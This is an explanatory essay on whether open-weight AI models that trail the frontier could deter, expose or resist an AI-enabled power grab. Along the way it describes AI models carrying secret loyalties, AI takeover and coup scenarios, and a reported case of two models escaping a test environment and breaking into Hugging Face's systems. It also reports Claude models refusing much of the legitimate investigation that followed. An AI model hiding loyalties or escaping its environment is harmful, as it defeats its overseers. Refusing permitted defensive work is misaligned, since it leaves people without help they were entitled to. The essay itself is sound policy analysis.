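# Whether Open AI Models That Trail the Frontier Can Check the Leading AI Actor

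## What a check on the leading AI actor would be

Open-weight AI models can be downloaded, run and modified by anyone. The most capable models are closed, meaning the companies that build them keep them on their own machines and either sell access or keep them to themselves. In 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

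That delay matters to people who worry about who will hold power once AI becomes very capable. A company, a government or a few people inside either might use a lead in AI to seize control of one or more countries. People disagree about whether a public with slightly older models could stop them, and the answer depends partly on what stopping them would involve.

### Weights, and who controls them

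An AI model is, in practical terms, a very large file of numbers called weights. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes weights as parameters that a model learns during training and that let it turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts. Once a model has been developed, copying its weights costs little, so it matters a great deal whether the developer releases them.

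An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for download. People often call such models "open source", but this is usually wrong because most releases leave out the training data and code (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through the developer's service, or not at all. The service may be a chat window or an interface that customers' own programs send requests to. Some developers also let customers adapt a closed model to their own tasks, but the developer still keeps the weights.

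A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can recall them afterwards. Hosting sites can remove a model, which deters casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can still run it and share it. The developer of a closed model can cut off access to it. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by suspending both for everyone, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order targeting foreign-national access* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic promised to start restoring access the next day, in a notice quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). If the models had been open, the order could not have removed the copies people had already downloaded.

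Running the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, even for someone who already has the files. According to Stead and Hobbs in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, three companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A newspaper could have a copy of the best open-weight model and still have to rent the machines to run it from a company it was investigating.

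### The public frontier and the internal one

The frontier is the most capable AI that exists at a given time. The public frontier is the best AI that outsiders can use, and the internal frontier is the best that any developer has. The internal frontier is usually more advanced because companies use new models in-house for weeks or months before releasing them. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it was holding back another model that had reached gold-medal level in the most prestigious mathematics competition. Acharya and Delaney, in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, expected OpenAI to keep that model internal for months.

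In 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. During limited internal use, OpenAI saw unwanted behaviour from this model that its existing tests had not caught. Outsiders learned of this behaviour when the company later chose to disclose it.

We can only guess how far public models will lag the best internal ones. *Model access for third-parties*, a post from mid-2026, guesses three to six months. It also says that labs will more likely than not withhold AI systems that outdo human AI researchers until they have built superintelligence. Whatever the right figure, the delays add up, so an open-weight model four months behind the public frontier is more than four months behind the leading developer's best internal model.

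### How AI could serve a power grab

A power grab is an illegitimate seizure of control over a state, or over the world, by a person or a small group, and it may take days or years. The main account of how AI could help with one is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It starts from the fact that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers can refuse to shoot and officials can stall, and a ruler who loses the cooperation of enough of them falls. The paper then considers what happens when AI surpasses the best human experts at the skills that matter for taking control, a level well beyond the systems of April 2025, when it was written.

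One danger is that a leader replaces those people with AI systems that developers have trained to obey only that leader. This could begin without anyone planning it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military under pressure from a foreign rival hurriedly buys robot soldiers. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority when the two conflict. Strikes and civil disobedience also lose much of their force if machines can do the strikers' jobs.

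Loyalties could also be secret. Suppose a chief executive has replaced most of the company's engineers with obedient AI. The executive tells these systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, and that generation builds it into the one after. Eventually the company sells a descendant to the army, where it passes security tests and serves the army until the executive orders otherwise. Researchers have built crude models that hide an aim until they can act on it, though in 2025 inserting a sophisticated loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing would have been very hard.

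Both of these routes require large institutions to have handed important jobs to AI, but exclusive access does not. If only a few people have superhuman AI help with weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, they can build their own force, break into the state's systems, or outmanoeuvre opponents within ordinary politics. Forethought imagines a company that has automated its research and its factories. When the government moves to break it up, the chief executive has the factories make swarms of tiny drones to neutralise key officials. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson put the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent, but called the number "very made up".

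The hope is that open-weight models would spread capabilities widely enough to provide a check. Forethought argues that if everyone had the same capabilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, since "different actors could keep each other in check". But it does not expect everyone to have the same capabilities by default. Developers will probably withhold the most dangerous capabilities and share the rest late, and once AI speeds up AI research, a delay of months could mean an enormous difference in capability. Even people with the same model may be far from equal if one of them has most of the chips to run it.

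Nor does Forethought want everything made public. It sorts capabilities by who should have them:

| Capability | Who should have it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy, persuasion and general intellectual work | The public wherever possible; otherwise many trusted parties, including company staff, auditors, all political parties, foreign governments and journalists | Mostly beneficial when widely held, and dangerous when one actor alone has it |
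| Hacking | First the people who secure critical systems, especially in AI companies and the military; others later | Defenders get time to repair flaws |
| AI research | Company staff, auditors and bodies such as AI safety institutes | Nobody can then create secret loyalties that others are unable to detect |
| Weapons research | No wide sharing; several government bodies oversee development and use | Terrorists and foreign adversaries could exploit it |

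Open-weight release fits only the strategic and general work in this scheme, because a developer cannot publish weights only to auditors and opposition parties. General-purpose models also cannot be sorted into the scheme's categories. If a model is good at finding flaws in software, anyone who downloads it can use that skill, whatever the developer released it for.

### Deterring, detecting, resisting, recovering

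The leading actor is the company, state, or small group within either that controls the most capable AI. A check on it is anything that deters, exposes, blocks or reverses a power grab. These jobs are done at different times, and a model good enough for one may be useless for another.

Deterrence works before anyone has tried to seize power. Forethought suspects that many potential usurpers are opportunists, who would act only if they had an easy chance. If so, a check can deter them by making success harder, even if they could still overcome it. Rival firms could use open-weight models to keep their products and research from falling too far behind, and other states could run them in their own data centres. A legislature with enough AI assistance to follow what the executive is doing is also harder to surprise. But deterrence depends on what the leader believes, so none of this will deter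 a leader who is confident of an overwhelming advantage.

Detection means finding the preparations, such as a hidden loyalty or a large block of computing power that nobody can account for. Tse and colleagues say one benefit of open weights is that regulators, civil society and researchers can examine the models for themselves. But examining an open model doesn't help them learn about the system that the leading actor runs in private. Journalists, auditors and courts could still use open-weight models to read procurement records or company filings in bulk, on their own machines, without passing sensitive documents to the company under suspicion. Hidden loyalties are harder to detect. Forethought warns that auditors whose AI is weaker than the leading company's may miss them. Auditors also need access to the suspect model's internals and training data, which no open-weight model can supply.

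Resistance takes place during the attempt, when judges rule on emergency decrees, legislators try to assemble, technicians try to keep intruders out of military networks, and citizens try to find out what is going on. A military coup, as Davidson explained it to AXRP, succeeds largely by convincing soldiers that it has already succeeded, which is why plotters seize radio stations. Citizens and journalists with their own AI tools might expose a false announcement in time to make a difference. Keeping a superior hacker out of a network requires more capable AI. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter whose signatories include Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, argues for open weights partly on the grounds that defenders need models with "comparable capabilities" to those of attackers. A model that trails the frontier may not meet that requirement.

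Recovery means undoing a power grab that has succeeded. Davidson mentioned a coup in Ghana whose leaders eventually gave way to a more democratic government because the country could not function without people who no longer wanted to cooperate. If AI replaced those people, their refusal to cooperate would no longer put pressure on a regime. Stead and Hobbs include irreversibility in their definition of extreme AI-driven power concentration, describing an order that "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". The permanence of released weights is most clearly valuable for recovery. A new ruler who controls the leading developer can cut opponents off from its models at once, but copies of open-weight models survive, and courts, ousted legislators or friendly states could use them to rebuild institutions without the ruler's AI. They would still need chips and electricity, which a regime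 can seize within its own borders.

### A company, a head of state, or one state against the rest

Who can stop an attempt to seize power depends on who makes it. If a company tries, the government can oppose it with an army, courts and the legal authority to inspect, but is likely to be weak technically. Davidson suggested that two AI developers with separately built systems could audit each other's models for secret loyalties, and that an army could give one firm's AI the power to shut down robots run by the other's. If no second company were close to the frontier, an open-weight model from an independent developer might perform some of these checks, provided it was capable enough to catch what the leader had hidden.

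A head of state already has the army, the police and legal powers over AI companies. A leader who seeks more power typically removes constraints one at a time, filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists, which gives opponents years to resist. Davidson worries that an executive who obtains powerful AI and denies similar AI to opponents would gain a large advantage in that struggle. Legislators, judges and journalists would then have good reason to want models that the executive could not order a company to switch off. However, the executive can download the same models and has more computers to run them on. There may also be no moment when anyone warns of the danger. Hadshar, interviewed by Qureshi, thinks power could become extremely concentrated without a coup, because the existing checks evolved to work at human speed.

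When one state tries to dominate others, its opponents are governments with armies and some data centres of their own. American companies now compete to sell AI abroad, which keeps prices down and spreads the benefits. Davidson fears that a dictator who had taken over the leading country could force those companies to charge extortionate rates, and that other countries would pay because they had no other source of powerful AI. Open-weight models are an inferior alternative, but they would weaken this economic pressure more readily than they would offset a lead in weapons.

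### The claim and the reply

Elements of both positions appeared in July 2026. The letter Microsoft published warned that relying on closed models leaves critical technology "in the hands of a few providers". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also lists decentralising power among the benefits of open-weight models. Anthropic answered the letter in a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. His main fear was an authoritarian government with more powerful AI than America's. He thought that whether such a government released its models was irrelevant to this fear, since it might train the most dangerous one in secret for its army and security services. He also doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

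People disagree about whether resisting a power grab takes a fixed amount of AI capability or as much as the leading actor has. Those who think a fixed amount is enough argue that once a capability is released, the public keeps it whatever the leader does next. In their view, courts, legislators, journalists, rival firms, other states and citizens can all use it, and it is enough to resist with even when the leader has something better.

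The reply is that a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overcome all opposition, arises only at the frontier, and no open-weight models are there. The public has roughly what the leader had some months earlier, and the leader's newer systems would win a struggle between the two.

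## Whether resisting takes enough capability or as much as the leader has

The hope that open-weight models could restrain a leading AI company or state rests on four premises:

1. It is dangerous for a few people to control the most powerful AI, whatever their intentions.
2. Publishing weights puts a capability into many hands, and nobody can take it back.
3. Far more people will use that capability to protect themselves and others than to do harm.
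4. What they have is enough to resist with, even if the leader has something better.

Supporters of open models have argued at length that concentrated power is dangerous and that most people can be trusted with AI. They have written much less about whether a trailing model is enough to check the leader, and two of their best-known essays assume that open models will trail by little or not at all.

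### Arguments for openness that assumed equality

In 2023 a white paper by researchers, many with ties to OpenAI and Google, proposed safety standards and possibly licences for developing the most advanced models. Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) objected that this would leave the full models with a few companies while everyone else used a restricted service. If AI progress stalled, Howard argued, ordinary liability law could deal with misuse, and licensing would at worst be unnecessary. But if AI became the most powerful technology in history, people with the full models could use them to build better ones, and nobody else would catch up. He therefore thought licensing was most dangerous in the future that worried its supporters. If the most powerful models were open instead, he expected most people to use them to create and to protect, since most people are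 not criminals, and experts on computer security and biological weapons could look for threats with the best tools available.

Howard's essay is an argument for equal access. He wrote that anyone without full access to the most powerful technology in history "can't possibly compete", but he also acknowledged that the best open models of July 2023 were about as good as the cheaper commercial ones and worse than GPT-4 or Claude. If people without full access can't compete, neither can people with last year's model, so his essay supports the view that open models can't check the leader once they fall behind.

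Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, published *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* in July 2024, when Meta released the weights of its Llama 3.1 models. He too warned against leaving AI in the hands of a few companies. On misuse, he argued that as long as everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to hold off malicious users. His argument was about large actors checking small ones. By the same reasoning, the public would lose to someone trying to seize power who also had the most computing power. A year later, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it open-sourced because of the risk from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*).

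The industry letter of July 2026 comes closer to supporting the idea that a trailing model can be enough. The companies wrote it after Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, approached the performance of the American frontier, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Microsoft and the other signatories recommended keeping frontier models for "genuine frontier problems" and using cheaper, specialised models everywhere else. They were writing about business and did not extend the argument to resisting a power grab, but if most problems don't need the best model, perhaps most of the work of resisting doesn't either. For defence against cyberattacks, however, they wanted models comparable to the attackers'.

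The letter also reflects commercial interests. Artzi (2026) points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that Nvidia gains when many firms train and run models and none is strong enough to develop its own chips. Academics such as Yoav Artzi need open models for their research, while the closed developers have high valuations to defend. A letter from chipmakers and software companies is weak evidence about how to stop a coup, though these interests don't show that the arguments are wrong.

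### Why the leader stays ahead

On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra compares defensive AI to the cars that police need to catch criminals who have cars. The leading AI companies have been within a few months of one another, but Cotra thinks that if AI greatly accelerates AI research, a company with even that small a lead could quickly build systems so powerful that all other AI would be far too weak to defend against them. People might then have to rely on the leading company's own model, such as Anthropic's Claude, to protect them from that same model. If the second-best closed model would be useless, an open-weight model that trailed it would be too. Cotra doesn't treat this outcome as certain, since it depends on how sharply progress accelerates. One remedy Cotra is considering is to make companies sell any model they use internally, which would narrow the gap without anyone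 publishing weights.

Some advocates of openness also doubt that trailing models would be enough. Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (2026), want more open science, but concede that weaker open models would not "resolve the underlying consolidation of power". They propose new public-interest institutions with the resources to work at the frontier. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), similarly wants a research commons with frontier-scale computing power. He accepts that its budget could not match those of the largest companies, but hopes that scarcity would push its researchers towards ideas those companies overlook.

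*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses a simple model to show how a capability can spread to almost everyone without the leader losing its advantage. A developer invests an amount of money *i* in computing power for training. That money buys operations, which produce an AI system with performance *p*, so *p = f(i)*. The function *f* improves over time because chips get cheaper and algorithms need fewer operations.

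Pilz and colleagues identify two effects of improvements in efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper to reach. Training a program to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model. Suppose a new skill, such as finding flaws in software, appears once performance passes a certain level. The largest investor gets there first, followed by a medium-sized company and eventually by an individual. But by the time improvements in efficiency have brought the skill within the individual's reach, they have also taken the largest investor far beyond it.

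The basic model assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from greater efficiency, and that people can use only the models they train themselves. In practice, the leaders have increased their spending faster than others and kept many of their algorithmic discoveries secret, which widens their lead. Open-weight releases narrow it, because people who can't afford to train a model can download one.

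The leader can still use any model that is released to the public. The US Defense Department has already deployed dozens of open-weight models, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon*. Downloading a model also doesn't enable people to build a better one. James Landay of Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, said that open weights determine whether people can run a model, but that they need truly open source releases to improve it and build the next one. People who can't build the next model depend on someone else continuing to release new ones.

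### Amodei's answer to the letter

Dario Amodei's fear of a powerful model trained in secret is a version of this relative-advantage argument. The rest of his statement for Anthropic is about the harm open-weight models could do. He opposes banning them and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agrees with the letter that they widen access, give customers more control, and strengthen competition for at least some uses. But he thinks they may be riskier than closed models because it is hard to put safeguards on them or monitor how people use them.

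Amodei's main example of a capability that would favour attackers comes from biology. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Defending against it would take years even if all went well, as the American programme to develop Covid vaccines showed. He presents this as a worry to investigate through testing, and wants all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to undergo mandatory safety tests before release. He also supports restrictions on selling chips to China and on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

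If regulators used testing to block open models that were good at hacking or weapons research, the public's models would stop improving at those skills while the leader's private systems could keep improving. That might be worth it to prevent a pandemic, but it would make open models less useful against a leader who was prepared to use the same skills.

### Threshold tasks and contests

Both views can be right about some of the work of resistance, because some tasks are threshold tasks and others are contests. A model can do a threshold task once it reaches a fixed level of capability, whatever anyone else's model can do. For example, an opposition party that needs an emergency decree in three languages needs a model that translates well, and it loses nothing if the president's model translates better. In a contest, the outcome depends on how capable each side is relative to the other. Defending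 a network is a contest, so a model that would have stopped every intruder a year ago may fail today against intruders with better models.

Pilz and colleagues describe both situations in economic terms. Some uses of AI have a performance ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, for example, so further progress hardly matters and followers can catch up. In zero-sum competition, such as financial trading, law and the fight for audiences' attention, people gain only by outdoing an opponent, and a small lead can bring very large rewards.

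The main tasks of resistance can be sorted as follows:

| Task | Kind | What could change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Threshold | Very little, once the model translates accurately |
| Analysing leaked documents | Mostly threshold | The leader could plant forgeries that a weaker model misses |
| Legal drafting | Mixed | A competent petition needs a fixed level of skill, but a trial has an opponent |
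| Organising people | Mixed | Lists, messages and transport are routine until the leader infiltrates the group |
| Patching known flaws | Mixed | The repair needs a fixed level of skill, but it has to come before the attack |
| Hacking and keeping hackers out | Contest | Each side looks for flaws that the other has missed |
| Strategy | Contest | A plan has to survive the opponent's response |
| Persuasion | Mostly contest | Authentic evidence may convince people even if the opponent is more eloquent |
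| Weapons research | Mostly contest | A weapon may be useless against a better defence, but some could kill many people anyway |

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, had to do a threshold task in July 2026, after two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into its systems. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) reports that Hugging Face first asked closed Claude models to help investigate. They refused much of the work because their safeguards treated studying an attack like launching one. An open-weight Chinese model, GLM-5.2, then helped the company work out what had happened. It didn't need to be better than the OpenAI models to analyse what they had done. The most capable model was less useful than GLM-5.2 because its owner had restricted it. This supports Howard's point about full access, although the analysis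 came after the break-in and doesn't show whether GLM-5.2 could have prevented it.

Nuclear weapons are an older example. Asawa and Gonzalez note that governments kept their weapons programmes secret, but independent scientists understood the underlying physics well enough to warn the public and push back against official policy. The scientists needed people willing to listen and enough knowledge to tell when a government was wrong, but not a bomb of their own.

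The leader can turn many threshold tasks into contests by interfering with them. A journalist with an open-weight model can search a million leaked emails for payments to a drone factory. But if the leader's AI has added ten thousand convincing fakes, the journalist's model has to outperform the forger's. Government lawyers opposing a court petition may have better AI than the petitioner, and enough of it to object to every sentence. Still, interference takes time and may alert people. Judges also decide cases partly on their merits, so the better-equipped side does not always win.

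Some of the most direct routes to power are contests. Forethought imagines a head of state who alone has superhuman political AI, wins landslide elections with perfectly judged messages, and then dissolves the legislature. Opponents with an older model could write good speeches and still lose. In weapons research, Forethought expects that a single AI project could contribute more intellectual work in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. If so, a public model that could design last year's best drone would not help much.

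### A contest in numbers

The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, gives a sense of what a deficit costs in a contest. It predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. If the weaker side trails by *D* points, its chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

In chess this is an expected score, which counts a draw as half a win, but we can ignore draws here. For a deficit of 200 points, 10^(200/400) is about 3.16, so the weaker side's chance is 1 divided by 4.16, or 24 per cent. The table also shows its chances over five contests, assuming that the result of one does not affect the others.

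| Points behind | Wins one contest | Wins at least one of five | Wins all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 100 | 36% | 89% | 0.6% |
| 200 | 24% | 75% | 0.08% |
| 400 | 9% | 38% | less than 0.001% |

A weaker side can therefore do quite well if it needs only one success. A newspaper that tries five ways of getting the truth past a censor may need only one to work. The technicians guarding a military network have to succeed every time, so even a 100-point deficit is very serious for them. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because a censor who blocked one route would learn something about the others.

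A threshold task might require a rating of 1,500. If the public's model is rated 1,600 and the leader's 2,000, the public can do the task, and it still can if the leader improves to 2,400. A public model rated 1,450 could not do it, even if the leader's were rated no higher. For threshold tasks, the disadvantage of trailing is the wait until the public's model is good enough.

In a contest, waiting helps the weaker side only if the gap narrows. If both sides gain 300 points, the weaker side has the same chance as before, because the formula depends only on the difference between them. The access and performance effects can likewise let the public do more each year without getting better at beating the leader.

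The Elo figures are illustrative, because there is no established way to convert months of lag into rating points. A four-month lag could mean a large deficit in hacking and a small one in persuasion. Real contests also depend on people and computing power, so the side with the better model may not be stronger overall.

### Whether each side could contain the other

Scott Alexander uses the frontier's lead as a reason not to panic about the danger that open-weight AI systems might themselves try to take over. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), he estimates that the closed frontier is about six months ahead of the best open model, and expects it to stay there. If the closed models were aligned, meaning that they reliably acted as their developers intended, they would have six months to warn people and prepare. He thinks the balance would still favour the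 defenders after that.

This is a problem for anyone who also hopes that open-weight models will restrain the frontier. If a six-month lead is enough to contain open models, it might also be enough to defeat a public that relies on them. Under some conditions, however, the lead could be enough to contain open models while they still restrain the frontier.

Containing a hostile AI system may involve different tasks from restraining a chief executive or a president. Containment means winning contests against the system, for instance by keeping it out of computer networks. Restraining a leader may depend more on tasks that require only a certain level of capability, such as exposing a secret order or helping a court to function. If so, the frontier's lead would matter a great deal for containing open models and much less for restraining the leader.

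If defence is easier than attack, each side could hold off the other. Suppose the leader is 200 Elo points ahead, but the defender gets a bonus of 300. When the leader attacks, the public has a net advantage of 100 points and wins 64 per cent of the time. When someone attacks the leader with an open model, the leader has an advantage of 500 points and wins 95 per cent of the time. If the bonus were less than 200 points, the public would probably lose when the leader attacked.

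The two sides may also have different allies. In Alexander's example, all the closed developers can work with governments against a dangerous open model. A company that tried to seize power might face the other closed developers, the government and a public with open-weight models, so the open models would not have to match the leader on their own. These allies help less if the person seizing power already runs the government, or if, as Cotra fears, the leader has pulled so far ahead that its rivals' models are useless too.

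Even under these conditions, the leader would have better warning of dangerous skills than the public. Frontier developers can see such a skill in their own models months before it appears in an open one, but the public has no similar early view of the leader's internal models.

Critics of open models also have to explain how these models can be too weak to restrain a powerful government but too dangerous to release. One answer comes from Amodei's biological example, in which making a pathogen could be a threshold task even if protecting a population from it is much harder. Another comes from hacking, since a trailing model may be able to break into a hospital that has neglected its security but not into the networks of the leading AI company. In both cases, the people whom open models could harm most easily are not the ones likely to seize power.

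Alexander himself is neutral about open weights, but he sees one benefit that doesn't depend on beating the frontier: people who own their AI could live more like independent farmers than like a company's serfs. Tech Policy Press points out that revoking access to a closed model affects only the provider's own customers, so it won't stop malicious users who were never customers. Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control* (2026) links customers' dependence on a provider to Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War. Its host expects the dispute to make open models look more important over time.

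### The price of releasing dangerous models

Open-weight models might help to restrain a leader and still do more harm than good. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (June 2025), Ryan Greenblatt tried to weigh the benefits against the harms. Anthropic had recently said it could not rule out that its Opus 4 model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. Greenblatt estimated that open-weight models with this ability would cause around 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only well-guarded closed models had it.

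Most of that figure comes from a small chance of a terrible pandemic. Greenblatt thought open models would raise the annual probability of a pandemic like Covid, which killed around 30 million people, by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, and his total is higher because he put the increase above that and allowed for deadlier outcomes. He called the estimate very uncertain, since it depends heavily on how many competent people want to commit bioterrorism.

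He still thought the benefits of releasing such models probably outweighed the deaths. He worried most that AI might escape human control and take over, which he considered about 30 per cent likely. Open weights let researchers outside the companies study and modify a model in ways that a closed service does not allow. They also make more people aware of what AI can do, which he thought would reduce the risk of a human coup as well. Because the deaths were much more certain than the benefits, he would not campaign for these releases, but he thought people worried about AI takeover should not campaign against them either.

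Commenters challenged the research benefit most directly. One wrote that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If small models are enough for research, developers could withhold the large ones with little loss to research. Another commenter replied that researchers did use models with 70 billion parameters and would probably move to somewhat larger ones.

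Neither of Greenblatt's benefits requires a model as good as the leader's. A legislator who has watched a downloaded model do something alarming may take the danger seriously even if a private company has a better one. But Greenblatt expected open releases to become harmful once models could significantly speed up AI research, perhaps by making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast, or could survive and copy themselves without human help. He doubted that large companies or governments would want to keep releasing weights by then. Forethought and Cotra expect the leader to pull away as AI accelerates AI research, so the public might stop receiving better models just as it began to lose contests by a wider margin. It could still use the older models for any threshold tasks they could already do.

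## Theory of attack and defence when one side has stronger AI

The harder it is to attack, the further behind a defender can be without losing. By an old military rule of thumb, an army needs about three times its opponent's strength at the point where it tries to break through. If that is right, defenders with half the attacker's strength at that point can stop the attack. If the ratio were reversed, defenders would need about three times the attacker's strength, and a public with slightly inferior tools would probably lose.

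Scholars call the relative ease of attack and defence the offence-defence balance. They often express it as a ratio of spending. If a state must spend $3 million to overcome a neighbour that has spent $1 million on defence, the balance is 3 to 1. An Elo bonus for the defender expresses the same idea in rating points. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) defines a balance for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of opponents, so there is no single balance for AI as a whole. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance and the Character of Cyber Conflict* (2025) adds that people also use the term for the damage attacks do or the difficulty of carrying them out. It concludes that an overall verdict on which side has the advantage in cyberspace is probably not very useful.

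### Finding and patching software flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe ask how the balance between attack and defence changes when both sides invest more, whereas many writers treat it as a fixed feature of a technology. If a country walls off half its border, an attacker can go round the wall, so the first half achieves little until the country builds the second. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940. The defence might have done better if both countries had had twice the resources.

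Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a simple model of "zero days", which are software flaws that the developers and users don't know about. An attacker gains one by finding a flaw that the defenders have missed. The model works as follows:

1. A system contains *N* flaws.
2. The attacker spends effort *A* on searching and finds *A* flaws on average, up to a maximum of *N*.
3. The defenders spend effort *D*, find *D* flaws, and patch them.
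4. Each side searches at random, so the defenders will have missed a share (*N* − *D*)/*N* of the flaws the attacker finds.
5. The attacker is left with this many usable flaws on average:

S = A × (N − D)/N

With ten flaws, the results are:

| Defenders' effort | Usable flaws if the attacker makes the same effort | Usable flaws if the attacker makes twice the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
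| 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders both search only a little for software flaws, they mostly find different ones, so more searching by both sides helps the attackers. Once the defenders have found most of the flaws, more searching helps the defenders, and an attacker with twice the resources gains very little because almost none are left. Better AI tools increase the effective effort on both sides, so Garfinkel and Dafoe expect automated searching to help attackers at first, other things being equal. It would help defenders later if they could find most flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones.

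The calculation is encouraging for people with weaker models, but it assumes that a weaker model can find the same flaws, only more slowly. Suppose the defenders' AI can recognise only eight of the ten flaws, however long it runs. An attacker whose AI can recognise all ten will always have two to use. More computers would not help the defenders, who would have to wait for a better model.

The model also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If their tools tended to find the same flaws, the defenders would do better, because their patches would remove more of what the attacker had found. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the hopeful result also depends on companies investing in security. With *D* at zero, the attacker can use every flaw it finds.

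Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the same pattern wherever defenders can eventually cover every point of attack and full coverage stops the attack. Missile defence probably doesn't meet these conditions. If each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of hitting its missile, then on average ten interceptors facing ten missiles let one through, and a hundred facing a hundred let ten through. A ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, because they would get in one another's way.

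### Numbers against quality

During the First World War, the engineer Frederick Lanchester wrote equations for how two forces wear each other down. Let *A* and *B* be the numbers of units on each side, and let *α* and *β* be the number of enemies that one unit on each side destroys per minute. If every unit can aim at any enemy, then

dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA

The quantities *αA*² and *βB*² therefore fall at the same rate, 2*αβAB*, so the side that starts with the larger one still has units left when the other has none. This is Lanchester's square law, in which a side's strength equals the quality of its units times the square of their number.

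Suppose the leading actor has 1,000 drones and the public's drones are a quarter as effective. The leader's strength is 4 × 1,000², or 4 million. The public can match that with 2,000 drones, since 1 × 2,000² is also 4 million. With 3,000 it would win and have about 2,200 left. Strength grows with the square of the number of drones because each extra drone adds firepower and also gives the enemy another target.

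Under Lanchester's linear law, strength equals quality times numbers, so the public would need 4,000 drones. This law applies when units fight one at a time, as in a narrow passage, or fire blindly into an area.

The advantage of numbers under the square law also depends on the drones fighting together. If the public's 2,000 drones arrive in two separate groups of 1,000, the leader destroys the first group and has 866 drones left, then destroys the second and has 707 left. This is a problem for a public whose resources are spread among many organisations that have never worked together.

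Military analysts use such equations widely (Lucas and Turkes, 2004, *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*), but the equations are a rough guide at best. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) found that neither law fitted the data from that Second World War campaign. Both laws leave out surprise and retreat, and assume that each side's effectiveness stays constant.

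Recent models of drone swarms give mixed support to the idea that numbers can replace quality. In *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026), defenders protect a valuable target from 50 attackers. Depending on how the model handled losses, the target needed about 52 or 65 defenders when the attackers had the better weapons, and 30 or 37 when the defenders did. In this model, defenders can make up for inferior weapons with greater numbers. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a scenario in which the attacking swarm suddenly became as effective as one 10 to 100 times its size once the range of the defenders' weapons fell below a critical distance.

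AI could create other cliff edges. If the leader's AI can jam the public's drones or take control of them, buying more drones of the same kind won't help. The public may not even have more drones than the leader, since the leader could easily have more factories as well as more chips.

### Surviving many attacks

If a defender stops each attack with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of surviving *n* attacks is *pⁿ*. A defender that stops 95 per cent of attacks has about a 36 per cent chance of surviving twenty (0.95²⁰).

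| Chance of stopping each attack | Survives 20 attacks | Survives 100 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.75% | 95% | 78% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

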